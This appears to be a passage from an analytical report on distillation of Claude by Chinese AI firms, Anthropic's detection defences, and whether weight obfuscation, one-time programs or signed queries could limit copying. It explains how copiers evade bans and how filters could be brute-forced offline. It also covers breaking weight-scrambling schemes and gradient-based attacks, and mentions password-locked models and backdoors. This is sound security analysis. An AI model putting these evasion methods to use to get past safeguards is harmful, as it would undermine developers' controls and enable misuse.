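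Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Fox News asked the accused companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for comment in February and had received no replies when it published its story.

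The commerce ministry's claim that distillation is common practice has some support. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. But this does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts. Sokhansanj thinks the clearest legal case against the copiers concerns how they got access, since the answers are hard to treat as stolen property. A copier never gets the weights or the source code, and any customer can receive ordinary answers.

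### Anthropic's new defences

Anthropic's September report describes several defences. The company traces groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of them together. It uses automated classifiers to detect requests that seem designed to extract training data, and it can block those requests and ban the accounts. It also asks some users to prove their identity and has Claude summarise its reasoning to make stolen transcripts less useful.

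On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced early evidence that newer methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure therefore concerns Claude's reasoning, and a copier may still be able to train on its ordinary answers. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it doesn't notice.

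Even a large percentage cut in exchanges can leave a copier with a useful amount of data. A 99% cut to Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day would leave about 30,000 daily. If those were as useful as before, a copier could gather 800,000 samples, as many as DeepSeek used to train its distilled models, in under four weeks. Gathering a thousand samples, enough for the s1 experiment, would take less than an hour. The defences would matter more if the copier needed hundreds of billions of tokens, or if the remaining exchanges were of poor quality.

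The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Anthropic can still block a customer's legitimate request and charge for it. At that rate, a provider with 100 million ordinary requests a day would wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. Those 100,000 would be about 3% of all blocked requests if the provider also blocked 3 million from a campaign like Alibaba's, but about 83% if it blocked 20,000 from one like Xiaomi's.

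Blocking accounts does not stop copiers who buy other people's conversations, as SenseTime did. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks. Those conversations may come from customers asking ordinary questions, which the provider has no reason to refuse.

### How much the copying explains

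The size and sophistication of the campaigns don't prove that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' work, though the three agencies argue that they do. A company might send millions of queries because they help a great deal, or because they help a little and cost almost nothing.

In February, Lambert tried to estimate the benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the dataset for fine-tuning Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. Overall, he did not consider distillation crucial to what these companies' models could do.

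Anthropic's later figures are much larger. If exchanges are as long as Lambert assumed, Alibaba's 151 million would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, up to a quarter of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3's base model. But that length is a guess. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 150 billion, and if Alibaba used many exchanges for other work, there would be even less training text.

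Lambert later gave reasons to think that distillation is becoming less important. Developers mainly use a teacher's text early in fine-tuning, to get a new kind of reasoning started, and typically use a set of about a million questions. The model then goes through a long process of reinforcement learning, where it has to learn from its own attempts. As developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, the earlier stage contributes less to the final result. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He still expects distillation to help a lot when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

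*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls text from frontier models a fantastic starting point for reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason Chinese companies keep up. She also pointed to innovation by Chinese researchers and other ways of obtaining trade secrets.

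Anthropic rates the benefit more highly. In its own experiments, it found that distillation could bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about either subject. The report gives no scores for these experiments. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News that the Chinese models' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company could not quantify them precisely.

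The two sides disagree more about what the companies could have done without distillation than about whether it helps. Access to American models can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Lambert notes that a company with money but too few chips can pay to generate training data with another company's model, which is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. A laboratory with plenty of chips could do more of this work with its own models. The blog Interconnected predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies that have their own data.

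Sokhansanj wants a US government testing centre to measure the effect directly, for example by checking whether openly available models can provide the same benefit. Such a study could train two copies of the same model, one with a frontier model's answers and one without, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. Comparing them would show how much the answers contributed apart from the later training, which can't be determined by counting exchanges.

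Anthropic's new defences may provide a rougher test of the agencies' view. If the defences work as well as Anthropic says and Chinese models soon fall further behind, that view will look more plausible. If the gap stays the same, the result will be harder to interpret, because the Chinese companies can still use the answers they have already collected and query other providers' models.

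## What perfect obfuscation would add for a frontier model

Hiding Claude's weights did not stop the campaigns to copy it, but it may have limited what the copiers got. Researchers have measured how much access to weights helps copiers, but only for small models on users' devices. They compare a copy built from queries alone with one built with the help of exposed or scrambled weights.

### Query-only copies of small models

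Zhou and colleagues count a defence as successful if an attacker who has the scrambled weights does no better than one who has only the model's answers to queries. They tested BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with between 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In each test, the developer fine-tunes a public model on private data for a single task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The attacker knows which public model the developer used, and uses queries to label a set of examples at most 1% as large as the developer's training set.

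| What the attacker has besides the answers | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% |
| Open weights | 91.1% |
| Weights scrambled by earlier schemes | 90.0% to 90.6% |
| Weights scrambled by Zhou and colleagues' new scheme | 62.2% |

The earlier schemes shuffle the columns of each weight matrix, rescale them, or add masks with a simple structure. Shuffling and rescaling preserve each column's direction, and fine-tuning barely changes it. Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 4) and (5, −1), and fine-tuning turns the first into (3.1, 3.9). The developer doubles this to (6.2, 7.8) and moves it elsewhere in the matrix. The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. The similarity is above 0.999 for (3, 4) and only 0.46 for (5, −1), so the attacker knows the column came from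 (3, 4). Shrinking it to the length of (3, 4) gives (3.11, 3.91), very close to the secret values. The attacker can then correct most of the remaining error by fine-tuning on the model's answers.

Some schemes change the scrambling every few rounds to make old observations useless. This can backfire because each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues needed only four such views to remove one kind of mask.

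*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for image classifiers that return only a label. It tests attacks on five network designs and four image datasets, with fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. Averaged over the 20 combinations, a copy made from queries alone classified 24% of the test images correctly, compared with 85% for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. Five existing schemes that keep only part of the model in a secure area of the chip still let the attacker reach between 72% and 81%.

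Li and colleagues' own scheme held the attacker to 29%. It leaves an ordinary public network exposed and trains small private additions that never leave the secure area, so the exposed part contains no secrets. The secure area does only about 3% of the computation. When they varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 on one dataset, they found no significant difference between this scheme and query access alone.

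Having the weights also helped attackers tell whether a picture was in the training set. They were right more than two-thirds of the time on average, while attackers with a query-only copy did no better than chance. Stronger attacks can get some of this information from a model's answers, so a query-only copy does not always hide it.

### Why frontier models may be different

Having the weights improved the copy by about 29 percentage points in one study and 61 in the other. Neither figure is a good guide to a frontier model, mainly because the attackers had so few answers. The largest dataset that Zhou and colleagues used has 393,000 examples, so 1% is about 3,900 answers. Each answer is one of three labels and carries at most 1.6 bits, so together they carry less than 800 bytes. A single chatbot reply of 1,000 tokens could in principle carry more than twice that total, and the campaigns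 against Claude collected millions of replies.

The query-only attacks may also have been weak. On film reviews, the query-only copy of the smaller Qwen model was right 51% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The attacker's model could already read English and had hundreds of labelled reviews to learn from, so a score this low suggests poor training more than a lack of information. A better query-only attack would reduce the advantage of having the weights.

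The averages for the new scheme match, but individual results differ widely. With ViT-Base, the attacker who used the scrambled weights got 53%, compared with 68% from queries alone. A real attacker would ignore weights that made the copy worse. With the smaller Qwen model on film reviews, the scrambled weights raised the score from 51% to 67%, so they may well have leaked some information. Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme only against an attack they had designed for older schemes, and they do not claim that it is secure in general.

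Other differences suggest that weights might matter more for a frontier model. The attackers in these studies started from a public model as capable as the developer's starting model and lacked only one narrow skill. A company copying a frontier model usually starts from something weaker, and the frontier model's answers may not make up the difference. On the other hand, a frontier model trained from scratch has no close public relative, so an attacker could not match its scrambled columns against known ones.

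### Releasing a model as if it were a black box

Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies could release obfuscated models without revealing more than they already do by answering queries. Customers would run the models on their own machines, which would save the companies the cost of computing answers. Nobody could read the network's design or reuse parts of it as a starting point for other tasks. They compare this to Microsoft Office, which Microsoft distributes as machine code without source code.

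Machine code is hard to read but easy to copy, so Microsoft relies on licences and activation checks to limit copying of Office. An obfuscated model would be as easy to copy as any other file, so a dishonest customer could sell access to the program instead of distilling it.

Kalavasis and colleagues also explain how to obfuscate a neural network. They round each input to *k* bits, rewrite the network as a Boolean circuit, obfuscate the circuit and turn the result back into a network. If a small change in the input can change the output by at most *L* times as much, rewriting the network as a circuit adds an error of at most *L*/2ᵏ. For *L* = 100 and *k* = 20, the error is less than 0.0001. A language model's inputs are tokens, so they need no rounding.

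The customer gets a file of weights, but these weights simulate logic gates, so fine-tuning them on new examples would probably break the program instead of teaching it anything.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and no known general obfuscator is anywhere near fast enough for a frontier model. But suppose a fast one existed and hid everything about this particular model that queries do not reveal. (No obfuscator can do this for every program, because some unavoidably leak more.) Suppose also that the developer puts the safety filters inside the program, that the program outputs only the final text, and that the customer runs it offline. The table compares this obfuscated copy with an API that returns only text and with open weights.

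| | API | Perfectly obfuscated copy | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Provider sets limits and prices | As many as the holder's machines can run | As many as the holder's machines can run |
| Logging | Provider can record every query | None | None |
| Bans | Provider can close accounts | Impossible | Impossible |
| Later correction | Provider can update the model for everyone | Only if the holder installs a new version | Only if the holder installs a new version |
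| Misuse by simply running the model | Filters, monitoring and bans | Built-in filters only | No lasting barrier |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the provider offers it | Not directly | Yes |
| Removal of safeguards | Only by finding prompts that get past them | Only by finding such prompts, with unlimited attempts | By fine-tuning or deleting them |
| Gradient-based attacks | Estimates from a limited number of queries | Estimates from unlimited queries | Direct calculation |
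| Inspection of internals | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Stay on the provider's servers | Stay hidden inside the program | Visible |

The obfuscated copy loses the protections that depend on the developer's servers and keeps those that depend on unreadable weights. Protection against gradient-based attacks is a partial exception. A gradient shows how the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly, and attackers follow it to find inputs that make a model misbehave. Anyone with the weights can compute a whole gradient in the time of a few ordinary runs.

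If a program returns scores, someone with only query access can estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so one estimate takes 150,529 queries. An API provider would probably notice this many queries, but someone with a local copy only has to wait for them to finish. Text doesn't allow tiny changes, so an attacker would try many replacement words and keep those that help, which also takes many queries.

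An input that fools one copy of a model fools every identical copy. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who unpack a phone app, extract its model and use it to design inputs that fool the same model on other people's phones. Its defence gives each phone a slightly different model, which reduced the attacks' success by 49% on average. Obfuscation in the strict sense cannot introduce such differences because it must leave the model's function unchanged. If the developer offers the same model through an API, someone with an obfuscated copy could use it to prepare attacks on the API in private.

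### What the holder can do without the weights

Someone with an obfuscated copy can distil it without interference from the developer, and needs no fake accounts or stolen payment cards. If the holder's machines generate 5,000 tokens a second, they would take about 16 days to produce the 7 billion tokens in the earlier cost estimate, which was based on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples.

The holder can attack the built-in safeguards in the same way. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past the filters, finding it takes about 28 hours on average at one attempt a second. An API provider could close the account after the first few hundred suspicious attempts, and could repair the filter if it noticed a successful one. The developer of an offline program doesn't see the attempts, and copies already in use keep the flaw.

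Many harmful uses don't require building a copy or changing the model. Someone who wants to find weaknesses in a hospital's computer network needs only the model's answers, which an obfuscator must preserve. If the filters let the request through, whoever holds the obfuscated model can run it against thousands of targets without anyone noticing. A developer that mainly fears this kind of misuse gains little from making the weights unreadable.

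Obfuscation also prevents honest customers from inspecting the model to find out why it made a mistake, or checking it for hidden behaviour such as a backdoor. An API has the same drawback, but its customers can at least expect the provider to fix reported faults.

### What the holder still cannot do

Distillation does not fully substitute for having the weights, as the web agent's poor results on long office tasks showed. A rival with a frontier model's weights could train the model further on new data and with reinforcement learning. With only an obfuscated copy, the rival would have to apply that training to a distilled student, which would start out weaker.

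That head start is hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning almost erased the disadvantage of students trained on reasoning summaries, but those students were small models. Nobody has published a frontier-scale comparison of training a model's own weights further and training a student on its answers.

Obfuscation does more to protect the safeguards, because the holder cannot fine-tune away the refusals or delete a filter. Distillation does not get around the refusals directly, because a question the model refuses produces no useful training example. But the protection is incomplete, because Anthropic found that a distilled model can pick up dangerous skills that its training exchanges barely covered.

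Being unable to fine-tune the program may limit its holder less than expected, because the holder can still write instructions for it, add documents to the prompt and connect it to other software. Instructions alone greatly improved some student models on spreadsheet tasks. A business that wants the model to follow its house style or search its records may not need to change any weights.

The value of perfect obfuscation depends on what the developer would otherwise do. A developer that was going to publish open weights could prevent users from removing its safeguards and stop others from building directly on its model. One that was going to offer an API would lose the ability to monitor use, ban users and correct the model later. In return, it would reach customers who need the model offline, and it would no longer pay for the computing to run it.

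### Programs that count their uses

A developer might try to limit the copying by making the program stop after 10,000 answers. Software cannot enforce such a limit by itself, because the holder can always go back to a saved copy in which the count is still zero. Obfuscating the counter doesn't help, because the holder can restore the saved copy without reading the counter.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs* (2008), showed that very simple hardware would be enough to enforce a limit. Their device, called a one-time memory, stores two secret keys. The user enters 0 or 1, receives the corresponding key and can never get the other one. Any program can run on top of such devices, with one device for each bit of the input, using a technique called a garbled circuit. For an AND gate, it works as follows:

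1. The developer chooses two random keys for each input of the gate and two for its output. In each pair, one key stands for 0 and the other for 1.
2. For each of the four possible pairs of inputs, the developer takes the key for the correct output and encrypts it with both input keys. The developer then shuffles the four encrypted entries.
3. A user who wants to enter 1 and 0 gets the key for 1 from the first device and the key for 0 from the second. Together they open only one entry, which contains the output key for 0.
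4. The user takes this key to the next gate. At the end of the circuit, the entries contain the actual output.

The user can't try another input because the devices no longer release the other keys. Goldwasser and colleagues added further protection against users who don't follow the steps, and extended the idea to programs that can run *k* times.

The method would be wholly impractical for a large language model because every run needs a new set of encrypted entries for every gate. If the model multiplies by 100 billion weights to produce one token, each multiplication takes 100 gates, and each gate has four 16-byte entries, then one token would use up 640 terabytes of them. In the simplest version, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would also use up about 17,000 one-time memories.

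A more practical option is a protected processor with a built-in counter. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this but preferred their simpler device, because a processor that does complicated work with secret keys gives attackers more chances to learn the keys from signals such as its power use. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) describes a system that uses a secure mode of ordinary Intel processors to keep a flag in protected memory and refuses to run the program again once the flag is set. The blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022) explains that the hardware required by the original design does not exist in practice, and discusses possible substitutes in phones and cloud services.

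All these solutions are only as secure as the hardware. In *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider this "shaky grounds" when a determined attacker physically has the device. They study whether quantum physics could replace the hardware, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. It cannot do so for deterministic programs, because the user can run the program, read the answer and reverse the computation. Reading an answer that was certain in advance does not disturb the quantum state, so the user recovers the program intact and can run it on another input.

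A program that makes random choices can resist this attack, because reading a random answer changes the state. Gupte and colleagues show how to build one-time versions of all such programs in an idealised model. They also prove that random-looking answers do not always guarantee meaningful protection. They mention one-time tokens for language models as a possible application.

A chatbot that picks its tokens at random is the right kind of program, but many of its answers are almost entirely predictable. Someone who asked it for the capital of France could probably read the answer, reverse the computation and recover the program nearly undamaged.

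### Answering only signed queries

The developer can also require permission for each query. The user sends the query to the developer, who signs it with a secret key. The obfuscated program checks the signature with a built-in public key and rejects the query if the signature is invalid or missing. Restarting the program doesn't let the user run unapproved queries, because a signature works only for the query that was signed. If the program makes random choices, it should derive them from the query and a hidden key, so that repeating a query gives the same answer.

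Requiring a signature on each query restores most of what the developer lost. The developer can count queries, keep records and stop signing for a customer it suspects of copying. It can also force customers to install a corrected version by refusing to sign queries for the old one.

But it restores them by requiring a server again, so the program no longer works offline and the developer sees what customers ask. An agent might need a new signature after every web page it reads. The remaining advantage over an API is that customers do most of the computing, since signing a query takes far less computation than answering it.

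In a blind signature, the signer does not see the message. This would let the developer count queries without reading them, but the developer could then no longer recognise suspicious ones. The developer could instead give the customer a small tamper-resistant chip that signs 10,000 queries and then stops. This would work offline, and the chip would have to protect only a key and a counter, not a whole frontier model. But the developer would still have no record of the queries, and anyone who extracted the key could make unlimited queries.

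The signature check would also have to remain secure after obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues put such a check inside the obfuscated program that carries their backdoor, to stop people from making new trigger inputs. Using it to lock an entire model would require a different proof. Every query has a valid signature, even if only the developer can find it, so the locked program is not equivalent to one that always refuses. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore does not directly guarantee that unsigned queries reveal nothing.

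### Which developers would gain most

Perfect obfuscation is most useful for secrets that a nearly correct copy of the model does not contain at all. A cryptographic key is the clearest example. Suppose a medical model signs each of its reports so that hospitals can check where the report came from. A student model trained on a million reports may learn to write very similar ones, but it can't sign them, and getting 99% of the key right would not help. Hiding the key therefore protects something that distillation cannot copy. The same is true of hidden triggers that identify a model.

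A developer can sometimes turn a skill into this kind of secret by locking it with a password. Suppose a program contains an ordinary model and an expert cybersecurity model, and runs the ordinary one unless the user enters a 128-bit password. The backdoors that Kalavasis and colleagues studied have the same structure, and their proof does not require the second model to be malicious. Under the same assumptions, people without the password could study the program for years and learn nothing about the expert model.

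Ordinary encryption would also keep the expert from people without the password. Obfuscation would better hide that an expert exists, and it could let approved customers use the expert without getting its weights. But the proof covers only people without the password. Approved customers could distil the expert by querying it, or pass the password on, and the developer could not cancel the password if the program runs offline.

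Obfuscation gives weaker protection to a rare skill without a lock, such as the one in the maritime law example. It helps the developer only as long as competitors don't know what to ask, and the developer usually has to tell customers about the skill to sell it.

Perfect obfuscation would give the least protection from copying to developers who sell general ability, because their models display that ability in ordinary answers, and a competitor can train a student model on those answers. Obfuscation would still stop the competitor from using the weights as a base for its own model, but how much that helps the developer depends on how good the public alternatives are. If an open model is nearly as capable, the competitor can start from that and train it on the obfuscated model's answers.
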